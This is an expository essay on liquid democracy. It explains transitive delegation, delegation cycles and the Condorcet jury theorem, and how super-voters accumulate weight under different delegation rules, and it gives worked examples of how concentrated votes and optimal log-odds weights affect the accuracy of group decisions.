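# Super-voters and weighted majority in delegative voting: how vote concentration affects the accuracy of group decisions

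## How delegated votes are passed on and counted

In delegative voting, also called liquid democracy, each person either votes on a question or delegates their vote to someone else. The person who receives a vote can use it or pass it on along with their own. This is called transitive delegation. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, then C casts all three votes. Supporters see the system as a compromise between direct democracy, in which everyone is expected to have a view on everything, and representative democracy, in which voters choose politicians for a fixed term and can do little until the next election.

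*Modeling Liquid Democracy*, a survey by Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, points out that the field has no settled vocabulary, so a few terms need defining first. The delegation graph shows who delegates to whom, with a dot for each voter and at most one arrow leaving each dot. A guru is a voter who does not delegate and so casts every vote that reaches them; Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018) use the word "sink" in *Liquid Democracy*. A guru's weight is the number of votes they cast, including their own. The group decides by weighted majority, meaning that an option wins if it has more than half of the total weight behind it. Researchers compare everything else with direct voting, in which nobody delegates and every weight is one.

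### From Dodgson to LiquidFeedback

Histories of the idea usually start with Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll. In *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884), he argued for districts that return several members each, and worried about votes wasted on candidates who already had enough. To avoid this waste, he proposed giving each elector one vote, which would become the "absolute property" of the candidate who received it. After the count, candidates could go before the returning officer and pool their votes. In Dodgson's example, a district elects five members, and candidates need 10,001 votes for one seat and 30,001 for three. Three "red" candidates hold 15,000, 8,001 and 7,500 votes. Only the first has enough for a seat alone, but their combined 30,501 votes elect all three.

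In Dodgson's scheme, candidates rather than voters transfer the votes. Later writers disagree about whether a vote could be transferred more than once. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) write in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* that candidates could pass on votes they had received through a transfer. Behrens (2017), in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, finds at most one transfer in Dodgson's book. The procedure fits Behrens's reading better because it consists of a single joint declaration.

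In 1967, the economist Gordon Tullock proposed giving each representative as many votes in the legislature as people who chose them. People could also choose themselves, follow the proceedings by broadcast and vote "by wire". Green-Armytage (2014) summarises the scheme in *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*. Miller (1969), in *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, imagined a computer console in every home. Citizens would use it to vote on each question or to appoint a proxy for as long as they liked, and they could dismiss the proxy at any time. Neither Tullock nor Miller wrote explicitly of proxies who appoint proxies. Behrens tentatively credits that idea to Bryan Ford, who described a "delegative democracy" in 2002.

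Behrens has a stake in this history because in late 2009 he, Axel Kistner, Andreas Nitsche and Björn Swierczek began to write LiquidFeedback, a program for drafting proposals and voting on them with transitive delegation. The phrase "liquid democracy" was older, but according to Grossi and colleagues it took on its present meaning only around 2009. The word "super-voter", meaning a guru with far more weight than most voters, comes from the arguments that followed the German Pirate Party's adoption of the software. Kling and colleagues wrote of "so-called super-voters" in their study of the party's records, so they were probably repeating a term that critics of the platform already used.

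### Nine voters, two chains and a cycle

Nine voters must accept or reject a proposal. Ann delegates to Bob, Bob to Cem and Cem to Dora, who votes. Eve delegates to Finn and Finn to Gita, who also votes. Hugo and Iris delegate to each other.

Each delegated vote passes from delegate to delegate until it reaches someone who votes directly. Suppose Ann's, Bob's and Cem's votes all reach Dora, who then has a weight of 4 with her own vote. Eve's and Finn's votes reach Gita, who has a weight of 3. Hugo and Iris delegate to each other, so their votes never reach anyone who votes directly. If those two votes are left out, and Dora accepts the proposal while Gita rejects it, it passes by 4 to 3. Dora alone decides the result, since Gita could not have changed it by voting differently.

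The weights change as soon as someone in the middle of a chain decides to vote. *The Principles of LiquidFeedback* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2014) explains that a delegation in LiquidFeedback is only a fallback, so taking part directly suspends it for that decision and leaves it in place for the next. If Bob votes after all, he casts two votes, his own and Ann's, and Dora is down to two, her own and Cem's. If he rejects the proposal, it fails by 5 votes to 2, and Ann's vote has changed sides without any action on her part.

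A LiquidFeedback member can delegate their vote on everything within an organisation, on one subject area such as traffic, or on a single issue. If several delegations cover an issue, the narrowest one applies. Each question therefore has its own delegation graph, and the same person may be a guru on public finance but delegate their vote on traffic.

Some practitioners therefore dislike the word "guru". Grossi and Nitsche (2026), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, observe that a member with no outgoing delegation might not vote, and that a member with one might still vote. The standing graph shows only potential weight, meaning the votes a member would cast if they voted and everyone who delegates to them, directly or through others, did not. The objection is fair for standing delegations, but it is much weaker if one redraws the graph for each decision, after accounting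 for suspended delegations, and uses "guru" for a person who ends a chain in that decision.

### Votes that go round in circles

Hugo and Iris delegate to each other, forming a delegation cycle. Researchers have written a surprising amount about such cycles, but Behrens and colleagues see no problem with them, because a cycle lasts only while nobody in it votes, and then it has no effect. If Hugo votes, his delegation to Iris lapses but hers to him remains, so he casts both votes. If Iris votes too, each of them casts one.

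If nobody in a delegation cycle votes directly, the cycle's members lose their votes, and so does everyone whose chain of delegations leads into it, as *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (2021) notes. Christoff and Grossi's *Liquid Democracy* (2016) objected to leaving cycles out of the count for this reason. Two people who delegate to each other at the end of several long chains could exclude the opinions of everyone in a connected part of the delegation graph.

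How often a delegation cycle wastes votes depends on turnout. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) models voters who each take part with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and name a default delegate for when they do not. Voters want their votes to end up with someone close to them in opinion. In one example, three voters who take part with probabilities 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 form a cycle, and two others with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 form another. A cycle wastes its votes only when every member stays away, which happens 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 11 percent, of the time for the first cycle and 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, of the time for the second.

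Practitioners say cycles rarely cause votes to be lost, which is true for the trio but far from true for the pair. The pair are still better off delegating to each other. With no delegation, one of them would go unrepresented in 70 percent of elections and the other in 90 percent. Voters can therefore have a reason to form a cycle on purpose. Brill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, once nobody can gain by switching delegates, every connected piece of the graph with more than one voter contains exactly one cycle.

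Researchers who study accuracy mostly treat cycles more harshly or exclude them. Kahng and colleagues assume that people delegate only to someone more competent than themselves, which makes cycles impossible. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) allows cycles but gives every vote caught in one a weight of zero. It still requires the correct option to win more than half of all the votes in the electorate, so the caught votes effectively count as wrong. The paper treats this as a worst case and mentions that LiquidFeedback ignores cycles.

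In a group of nine, the choice of convention can reverse the result. Suppose accepting the proposal is the right decision and, as before, Dora accepts it and Gita rejects it.

| What becomes of Hugo's and Iris's votes | Accept | Reject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| They drop out, as in LiquidFeedback | 4 | 3 | Accept |
| They count as wrong, as in the model of Halpern and colleagues | 4 | 5 | Reject |
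| Hugo votes to accept, Iris stays away | 6 | 3 | Accept |
| Hugo votes to reject, Iris stays away | 4 | 5 | Reject |
| Hugo votes to accept, Iris to reject | 5 | 4 | Accept |

### Competence and the jury theorem

In the standard model for studying accuracy, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, although many political questions have no right answer. Each voter *i* has a competence *pᵢ*, the probability that they pick the correct option when they vote directly. Votes are independent given everyone's competence, so one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely.

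Write *V*ᵢ = 1 if voter *i* would vote correctly and *V*ᵢ = 0 if not, and let *w*ᵢ be the voter's weight, which is zero for anyone who delegates. In a group of *n* voters the decision is correct when

*w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*V*ₙ > *n*/2.

Group accuracy is the probability that the weighted majority decision is correct. When votes caught in delegation cycles are not counted, the total weight of the votes cast replaces *n*.

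A delegation rule, or "delegation mechanism" in the papers, gives each voter a probability of voting and a probability of delegating to each of the others. To compute a decision, Kahng and colleagues first draw a delegation graph at random from the rule and add up the weights. They then let each guru vote correctly with a probability equal to the guru's own competence, and take the weighted majority. A delegator's competence plays no part in these last two steps, but it can affect the delegation graph, for example if the rule makes weaker voters more likely to delegate.

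Suppose that, among the same nine voters, Dora has a competence of 0.8, Gita 0.7 and the other seven 0.6. If the votes in the cycle are dropped, Dora outvotes Gita, so the group's accuracy equals Dora's competence, 0.8. If the votes in the cycle count as wrong, the group is right only when Dora and Gita both are, so its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Direct voting by all nine has an accuracy of about 0.801, slightly higher than Dora's alone, even though the other eight are all less competent than she is.

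Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, shows why direct voting does this well. In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that an odd number of people vote independently on two options, one of which is correct, and that a simple majority decides. Each voter has the same competence *p*, which is above one half but below 1. Under these conditions, the majority decision of three or more voters is more likely to be correct than any single voter's choice. Its accuracy rises with every two voters who join and approaches certainty as the group grows.

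If three voters are each right independently with probability *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right with probability 0.648, which rises to 0.733 for nine voters and about 0.98 for 101. This follows from the law of large numbers. In a big group, the share of correct votes settles close to 60 percent, and the chance that it falls below 50 percent becomes tiny. Kahng and colleagues use this result for their benchmark, in which direct voting among people who are each right two times in three becomes almost certain to succeed as their number grows.

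Voters do not need to be equally competent for the majority's accuracy to approach certainty as the group grows. It is enough that their average competence stays clearly above one half. Nine voters with a competence of 0.4 reach the right answer only about 27 percent of the time, and adding more voters like them lowers that figure. Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice. If 101 voters all take their opinion from the same newspaper, their majority is right exactly as often as the newspaper is.

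By delegating, voters deliberately give up some of that independence. Dora and Gita still make their mistakes separately, but Dora's four votes are right or wrong together, so they count as one opinion for the purposes of the theorem. In return, Ann, Bob and Cem have their votes cast by a better judge than themselves. In the group of nine, the loss of three independent votes and the gain of 0.2 in competence roughly cancelled out. In a group of thousands, the net effect depends on how many votes end up with the same delegate.

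## How votes accumulate on a few people

A voter can accumulate many votes even if few people delegate to them directly. Suppose 1,023 people delegate in layers. In the bottom layer, 512 people delegate in pairs to 256 others, who delegate in pairs to 128, and so on up to two people who both delegate to Rosa. Nobody receives more than two direct delegations, yet Rosa casts all 1,023 votes. If people could not pass on the votes they receive, she would cast only three.

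Rosa has this weight only if the other 1,022 people all rely on their delegates. In *Power in Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026) assume that everyone who has named a delegate relies on that delegate with probability *p* and votes directly otherwise. (From here on, *p* without a subscript means this probability, not competence.) A vote that starts *k* steps from Rosa reaches her with probability *p*ᵏ, because its owner and everyone in between must delegate. There are 2ᵏ people at that distance, so her expected weight is 1 + 2*p* + 4*p*² + … + 512*p*⁹. This binary tree falls between two extreme shapes, a star in which everyone delegates directly to one person and a single long chain.

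| Shape, with 1,023 voters | Most direct delegations to anyone | Top weight if everyone else delegates | Expected top weight, *p* = 0.5 | Expected top weight, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1,022 | 1,023 | 512 | 921 |
| Binary tree | 2 | 1,023 | 10 | 445 |
| Chain | 1 | 1,023 | 2 | 10 |

Grossi and colleagues conclude that transitivity limits power once people can suspend their delegations, since a chain of any length adds at most *p*/(1 − *p*) votes to the weight of the person at its end. The limit is one vote at *p* = 0.5 and nine at *p* = 0.9. They are right about chains, but the argument is weaker for trees. Each further step from Rosa doubles the number of voters and multiplies the chance of a vote reaching her by *p*, so above *p* = 0.5 each layer adds more expected votes than the layer before it. At *p* = 0.9, the 512 people at the bottom supply about 198 of her 445 expected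 votes.

### How an early lead grows

Real voters choose their own delegates instead of being arranged in a tree. In one delegation rule that Halpern and colleagues study, each voter delegates with a fixed probability *p* and picks the delegate at random from all the voters more competent than themselves. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their paper, calls this "upward delegation".

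The resulting delegation graph is easiest to follow if the voters enter one at a time, from the most competent to the least. The first voter has nobody to delegate to and becomes a guru. The second delegates to the first with probability *p* and otherwise starts a new group. Each later voter either votes directly, starting a group of one, or delegates to someone who has already entered. A vote delegated to any member of a group reaches the same guru, so a group's chance of gaining the newcomer is proportional to its size.

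Suppose ten voters have entered and formed groups of six, three and one. At *p* = 0.5, the eleventh voter joins the group of six with probability 0.3, joins the group of three with probability 0.15, joins the lone guru with probability 0.05, or starts a fourth group with probability 0.5. Large groups therefore grow faster than small ones, even though nobody in this model looks for a popular delegate.

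The economist Herbert Simon described this process in 1955, and researchers have since applied it to word counts, citations and links between web pages. It is also known as an infinite Pólya urn, in which each new ball either starts a new bin or joins an existing one with a probability proportional to the number of balls already in it.

The expected weight of the most competent voter follows from a short calculation. Let *S*ₜ be that voter's weight after *t* voters have entered. The next voter adds one vote to it with probability *pS*ₜ/*t*, so on average the weight grows by a factor of 1 + *p*/*t*. The weight starts at 1, and multiplying the factors together gives, for *n* voters,

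E[*S*ₙ] = (1 + *p*)(1 + *p*/2)(1 + *p*/3) … (1 + *p*/(*n* − 1)) = Γ(*n* + *p*) / (Γ(1 + *p*) Γ(*n*)) ≈ *n*ᵖ / Γ(1 + *p*).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For *p* between 0 and 1, Γ(1 + *p*) lies between 0.88 and 1, so the expected weight is always close to *n*ᵖ. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) derives the same formula for people who join a platform one after another and delegate only to earlier members. An early place in the order can therefore represent either competence or seniority.

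With 10,000 voters and *p* = 0.5, the most competent voter can expect 100/0.886, or about 113 votes. At *p* = 0.9, the figure is 3,981/0.962, or about 4,100. Very few of these votes are delegated directly to that voter. The voter in place *t* picks the top voter with probability *p*/(*t* − 1), and these probabilities add up to about 5 direct delegations at *p* = 0.5 and 9 at *p* = 0.9.

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. Applying the same method to the square of the weight gives a standard deviation of about 85 votes at *p* = 0.5 and 1,330 at *p* = 0.9. At *p* = 0.9, it would not be unusual for one person to hold an outright majority.

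### A share that shrinks very slowly

The top weight is roughly *n*ᵖ⁻¹ as a share of all votes, which goes to zero as the electorate grows. Berinsky and colleagues similarly prove that, with probability approaching 1, the largest weight of any voter stays below *n*^δ for some δ smaller than 1. Their accuracy theorem for this rule depends on that bound.

How much comfort this gives a real organisation depends heavily on *p*:

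| Voters | Expected top share, *p* = 0.5 | Expected top share, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11% | 26% |

Halving the largest guru's share takes four times as many voters at *p* = 0.5 but 1,024 times as many at *p* = 0.9. Reducing it to 1 percent at *p* = 0.9 would take about 10²⁰ voters, over ten billion times the population of the Earth. A guru with 4,139 of 10,000 votes needs only 15 percent of the remaining votes to win. The proved bound is looser than this. The proof requires δ to be larger than 3/4 + *p*/4, which is 0.975 at *p* = 0.9, so the bound for 10,000 voters is at least about 7,900 votes. Even if the largest share tends to zero as the number of voters grows, one person could therefore still decide nearly everything in any electorate that could exist.

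The most competent voter does not always end up with the most votes, so the average largest weight is somewhat higher than these figures, but it grows at the same rate. Gu and Yuan (2024), in *Size distribution of clusters in site-percolation on random recursive tree*, study a tree in which each newcomer attaches to a random earlier member. If each link is then cut with probability 1 − *p*, the remaining pieces have the same sizes as the groups of delegators here. They prove that the largest piece is of order *n*ᵖ. *Can the root cluster remain largest forever in random recursive tree percolation?* (Zheng, 2026) shows that the first group has a positive probability of staying ahead of infinitely many later groups, even though the largest of them grow on the same *n*ᵖ scale. This probability rises with *p* and falls towards zero as *p* does.

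When most people delegate, the first group usually has a long lead. Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues (2016), in *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage*, calculate that the first group is about 1/(1 − *p*) times as large as the pattern of the other groups would suggest, or ten times at *p* = 0.9. In an electorate of 10,000, their approximation gives the first group about 4,100 votes and the second about 500. About 1,000 of the 10,000 voters do not delegate, and slightly more than half of these gurus cast only their own vote.

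### Why random choices keep weights small

Suppose that voters have some sense of their own competence but know nothing about anyone else's. Less competent voters are more likely to delegate, and those who delegate choose someone at random from the whole electorate. Halpern and colleagues prove that the largest weight is then at most of order log *n*, with probability approaching 1 as *n* grows.

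To see why, start from one guru and trace the delegations backwards. If *p* is now the average chance of delegating, each of the other *n* − 1 voters delegates directly to this guru with probability *p*/(*n* − 1), so the guru receives *p* direct delegations on average. Each of those delegators also receives *p* on average, which makes *p*² voters two steps away, *p*³ three steps away, and so on. The guru's expected weight is

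1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*),

which is 2 at *p* = 0.5 and 10 at *p* = 0.9, whether the electorate has ten thousand members or ten million.

This is a branching process, the standard model of a family tree in which each person has a random number of children. Here the average is below one child per person, so the tree dies out. The chance that it reaches size *s* falls roughly like e^(−*cs*), where *c* depends on *p*. Among *n* voters, the expected number of trees of that size is about *n*e^(−*cs*). This number drops below one when *s* passes (log *n*)/*c*, so larger trees are unlikely to appear. Random choices can also produce delegation cycles, but with high probability these catch only a share of the votes that shrinks toward zero as *n* grows.

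The constant *c* matters in practice because it falls from about 0.19 at *p* = 0.5 to 0.005 at *p* = 0.9. The standard formula for the size of such trees gives a largest weight among 10,000 voters of roughly 25 at *p* = 0.5 and 350 at *p* = 0.9. Most people would still call someone with 350 votes a super-voter, though this is far fewer than the 4,100 votes that upward delegation produces.

The same backward count explains why upward delegation is so different. When voters delegate only to someone better, those near the top have fewer people to choose from. The second-best voter has only one possible delegate and the third-best has two. The voter in place *k* receives about *p* log(*n*/*k*) direct delegations on average, which at *p* = 0.9 exceeds one for roughly the top third of the electorate. The family tree there grows from one generation to the next instead of dying out.

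In these models, severe concentration comes from delegators who never misjudge their delegate. A milder preference for competence does not cause it. Berinsky and colleagues also analyse a rule under which better voters are more likely to be chosen as delegates, but no voter is more than a fixed number of times as likely to be chosen as any other. The largest weight is again at most of order log *n*. If delegators pick the best voter three times as often as the average voter, that voter's expected weight is at most about 1 + 3*p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9 this bound is 28 votes, however large the electorate.

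### When everyone knows the same few people

People choose delegates from among those they have heard of, and some people are much better known than others. Gölz and colleagues model this by letting newcomers favour earlier members who already receive many direct delegations. The chance that a newcomer chooses a given member is proportional to (direct delegations received + 1)^γ, where γ measures how strongly popularity attracts more delegations. At γ = 0, popularity has no influence, and the process is the same one that gave 113 and 4,100 votes.

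Setting γ = 1 gives the same weights, after a small change in how the model treats gurus. Choosing by popularity is then equivalent to picking a member at random and tossing a coin to decide whether to move on to that member's own delegate. The coin toss doesn't affect which guru receives the vote. Stronger popularity effects do change the weights. In simulations with γ = 2, one voter received nearly all the delegated votes. Gölz and colleagues consider this unrealistic, but they see a resemblance between increasing γ and the change Kling and colleagues described in the Pirate Party's network, which drifted from a web of friendships towards super-voters with ordinary members attached.

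Some people may also be famous before anyone delegates. Kahng and colleagues allow people to delegate only to their neighbours in a social network, and the shape of that network can almost entirely determine the weights. Suppose everyone in an electorate of 10,000 knows the same ten public figures and nobody else. The ten vote directly, and half of the others delegate, each to one of the ten at random. Each public figure then casts about 500 votes, or 5 percent of the total. In an electorate of a million, each would still cast about 5 percent, or 50,000 votes. If there were only one such figure, that person would cast just over half of the votes in an electorate of any size. Banning people from passing on votes they receive would make no difference, because these votes are delegated only once.

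Berinsky and colleagues argue that their model can account for a social network, because the chance of delegating to someone can include the chance of having heard of them. This works for ordinary differences in how well known people are. But their logarithmic bound requires the chance of picking any particular person to fall in inverse proportion to the size of the electorate. That assumption doesn't fit a party leader or television presenter whom every new voter already knows.

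## What concentration does to the accuracy of a weighted majority

Delegation gives a group better judgement but fewer independent opinions. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes how concentrated votes can raise apparent competence but make the majority less reliable. Whether a group gains depends on how much better its gurus are and how many remain.

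Let *X* be the number of votes for the correct option, so that the group decides correctly when *X* is more than *n*/2. If gurus vote independently and no votes disappear in delegation cycles, *X* has

mean = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

variance = *w*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *w*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) + … + *w*ₙ²*p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ).

Delegating to a better judge raises the mean of *X*. The variance measures how widely *X* spreads around that mean. Each guru's weight is squared in the variance because all of a guru's votes are right or wrong together. Ten people with one vote each and a competence of 0.7 add 10 × 0.21 = 2.1 to the variance, while one guru of the same competence with ten votes adds 100 × 0.21 = 21.

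The effective number of votes expresses the spread of weights as a single figure:

*n*ₑ = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)² / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²).

With equal weights, the effective number *n*ₑ is the number of gurus. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament when some are much larger than others. If one guru holds a share *s* of the votes, *n*ₑ stays below 1/*s*², however many other gurus there are. Under upward delegation with 10,000 voters and a 0.9 chance of delegating, the most competent voter can expect about 4,100 votes. With that 41% share, *n*ₑ is below six, even though about 1,000 people vote.

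If all gurus have the same competence *c*, the share of correct votes has a mean of *c* and a standard deviation of √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*ₑ). What matters is how many standard deviations the mean lies above one half:

*z* = (*c* − ½)√*n*ₑ / √(*c*(1 − *c*)).

On a normal curve, *z* = 1 corresponds to an accuracy of about 84 percent and *z* = 2 to about 98 percent. The normal approximation works well when several gurus have similar weights but badly when one dominates. Dora's four votes and Gita's three give an effective number of 1.96, but Gita can never change the result because Dora always outvotes her.

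Halpern and colleagues use a cruder bound that holds for any set of weights. Since *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) is never more than ¼, the variance is at most *Mn*/4, where *M* is the largest weight. (Their proof uses the looser limit *Mn*, which is enough for their theorem.) Suppose the mean share of correct votes is ½ + *a*. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, the chance of a wrong decision is at most (*M*/*n*)/(4*a*²), where *M*/*n* is the largest share. With *a* = 0.2 and a largest share of 1 percent, the group errs at most about 6 percent of the time. With a largest share of 10 percent, the bound is 62 percent, which is too high to be useful. The bound still proves that the chance of error approaches zero as the group grows, if the largest share shrinks to zero and the mean stays clearly above one half.

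### One guru, five gurus or 105

*Liquid Democracy*, by Kahng and colleagues, gives the simplest example of concentration making a group less accurate. One person at the centre of a star has a competence of 4/5, and everyone else knows only that person and has a competence of 2/3. If everyone delegates to the centre, the group is right 80 percent of the time, whatever its size. Direct voting is also right 80 percent of the time with three voters, but it reaches 88 percent with nine and passes 99.9 percent with 101. Delegation therefore makes the larger groups less accurate even though every delegator chooses someone more competent. Kahng and colleagues extended the example into a proof that no rule under which people look only at their own neighbours can both beat direct voting by a fixed margin in some cases and never lose much to it in large groups.

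The star compares delegation with a crowd that is already good. Suppose instead that 105 people include five with a competence of 0.7, and the other hundred delegate to these five in equal numbers. Each guru then casts 21 votes, and the group is right when at least three gurus are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If the average competence of all 105 voters is 0.6, direct voting has an accuracy of about 0.98. Delegating to the five gurus raises the average competence behind each vote from 0.6 to 0.7 but makes errors roughly nine times as frequent. The gurus would need a competence of about 0.87 to match direct voting. If the average competence of all voters is 0.48, direct voting has an accuracy of only about 0.34, and delegating to the same five gurus improves accuracy greatly.

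The second case doesn't require good gurus. Five people with a competence of 0.48 together reach the right decision about 46 percent of the time, still better than 34 percent, because a group whose members are slightly more likely to be wrong than right becomes less accurate as more of them vote.

The five gurus beat direct voting if the average competence is below about 0.55. In a group of 1,005 with the same five gurus, the cut-off is about 0.515. As the group grows, the cut-off approaches 0.5, so in a very large electorate a few imperfect gurus can help only if the voters would probably have chosen wrongly without them.

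Much of the harm in the first case comes from the number of gurus. The next table keeps their competence at 0.7 and varies how many of them share the 105 votes.

| Gurus | Votes each | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.95 |
| 21 | 5 | 0.97 |
| 35 | 3 | 0.99 |

With 35 gurus, delegation does better than direct voting when average competence is 0.6, even though two-thirds of the group still give up their own opinions. This requires the group to have 35 good judges and to spread its votes among them.

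### The weight a better judge deserves

Equal weights waste information when some people are better judges than others. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman present the same result, which Shapley had proved in 1979, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). They later learned that it was already known in pattern recognition and the theory of automata.

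The proof compares two explanations of the same votes. Suppose the people in set *A* vote to accept and those in set *B* vote to reject. If accepting is correct, everyone in *A* is right and everyone in *B* is wrong. The probability of exactly these votes is then the product of *pᵢ* over *A* times the product of 1 − *pᵢ* over *B*. If rejecting is correct, the probability is the product of 1 − *pᵢ* over *A* times the product of *pᵢ* over *B*. When both options were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the group should choose whichever makes the votes more probable. Dividing one product by the other, it should accept if

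product over *A* of *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*) > product over *B* of *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*).

The ratio *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*) is the odds that voter *i* is right. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, as Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, set out. The best rule is therefore a weighted majority in which each voter's weight is

*w*ᵢ = log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)).

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the outcome of the vote, so the base of the logarithm doesn't matter. The next table sets the weight of a voter with a competence of 0.6 to 1.

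| Competence | Odds of being right | Optimal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 2.09 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.42 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.42 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 11.33 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 17.03 |

A voter with accuracy 0.8 should get about 3.4 times the weight of one with accuracy 0.6. If four voters at 0.6 all disagree with that voter, the group should side with the four, since their combined odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, against 4 to 1. A voter with accuracy below 0.5 should get a negative weight, which means the group counts their vote for the other side. Delegative voting has no negative weights, but such a voter can reduce their weight to zero by delegating. The optimal weight for a voter who only guesses, with accuracy 0.5, is zero, so the group loses no information when that voter delegates.

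A person's optimal weight depends only on their own competence, but their power also depends on the rest of the group. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people have competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The third person's optimal weight is larger than the other two combined, so the best rule lets that person decide alone and is right 70 percent of the time, against 67 percent for a simple majority. If the first person improves to 0.65, any two people outweigh the third, and a simple majority becomes the best rule, at 72 percent. *Are two better than one* states that, in any group of three, a simple majority beats the best member if any two optimal weights add up to more than the third.

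The derivation also assumes that votes are independent and that the two possible mistakes are equally serious. If one option is more likely to be correct before anyone votes, or one mistake is worse than the other, Shapley and Grofman would keep the weights but require more than a bare majority for one of the options.

### Five voters with two experts among them

Delegation moves weight from worse judges to better ones, but it moves whole votes, so the judgment of anyone who delegates no longer counts. Grofman's example, which prompted Shapley to look for the theorem, illustrates this loss with two experts of competence 0.9 and three other voters of competence 0.6. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2021) applies delegation to the same five people.

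| What the three others do | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All vote | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.877 |
| One delegates to an expert | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.918 |
| One delegates to each expert, the third votes | 2, 2, 1 | 0.918 |
| Two delegate to the same expert | 3, 1, 1 | 0.900 |
| All three delegate to experts | 4, 1 or 3, 2 | 0.900 |
| All vote with optimal weights | 1.96, 1.96, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | 0.927 |

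The first delegation raises accuracy by four percentage points. After the third, one expert always holds a majority, so the other expert's opinion has no effect and the group does no better than a single person with a competence of 0.9.

Under the optimal weights, the experts decide the outcome when they agree. When they disagree, their votes cancel and the majority of the other three decides. That majority is right 64.8 percent of the time, so the group's accuracy is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 ≈ 0.927. If one voter has delegated to each expert, only one person is left to break ties. That person is right 60 percent of the time, so accuracy falls to 0.918. According to Zhang and Grossi, no way of delegating whole votes does better than 0.918 here. They reach the optimum by letting people split their votes among several delegates.

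The exact weights matter less than which voters can outvote which others. Shapley and Grofman point out that, in a group of two experts and three other voters, weights of 0.26 for each expert and 0.16 for each of the others produce the same winners as weights of 0.47 and 0.02. In both cases, the experts prevail when they agree, and the other three decide when the experts split. A super-voter can therefore have more weight than the formula prescribes without reducing accuracy, as long as the extra weight never changes a result.

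Delegating to a less accurate voter instead of an expert can even make the group more accurate. When two people have delegated to the same expert, she decides every outcome alone, with an accuracy of 0.900. If one of them switches to the remaining voter at 0.6, the weights become 2, 1 and 2. Any two gurus can now outvote the third, and accuracy rises to 0.918. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) accepts that such cases exist but dismisses them as unimportant in practice, because a large electorate with a limit on weights and a minimum number of gurus would decide correctly anyway. That argument is reasonable for an electorate with such limits and an average competence above one half, but it doesn't apply to a system with no limit on weights.

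### How many votes a super-voter can justify

Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023), in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, use the optimal weights to calculate how many votes an expert should hold after delegation. They consider one expert among equally competent ordinary voters. The number is the expert's log-odds of being correct divided by an ordinary voter's, rounded down and capped at a bare majority. With a bare majority, the expert decides alone, so further votes make no difference. The result applies when nobody's decision to delegate depends on which option they favour.

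Suppose the expert already holds two votes and another voter considers delegating to her. This changes the result only if the two disagree and the delegator's side would otherwise win by one vote. In that case, the ordinary voters on the delegator's side outnumber those on the expert's side by three. Delegation replaces the net opinion of three ordinary voters with the expert's, which is worthwhile only if her log-odds are at least three times theirs. The number of votes she should hold therefore does not depend on the size of the group.

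In Kahng and colleagues' star, the centre has odds of 4 to 1 of being right and the others have odds of 2 to 1, so the ratio of their ideal weights is log 4/log 2 = 2. The centre should therefore have two votes, so only one other person should delegate to it.

Dhillon and colleagues give an example with one expert at 0.7 and eight voters at 0.6. The ratio is 2.09, so again only one person should delegate. Direct voting has an accuracy of 0.757, and this single delegation, the best possible, raises it to 0.759. If two people delegate to the expert and the other six form pairs in which one delegates to the other, the weights are 3, 2, 2 and 2. This moderate overuse of delegation lowers accuracy to 0.720, which is 3.7 percentage points below direct voting.

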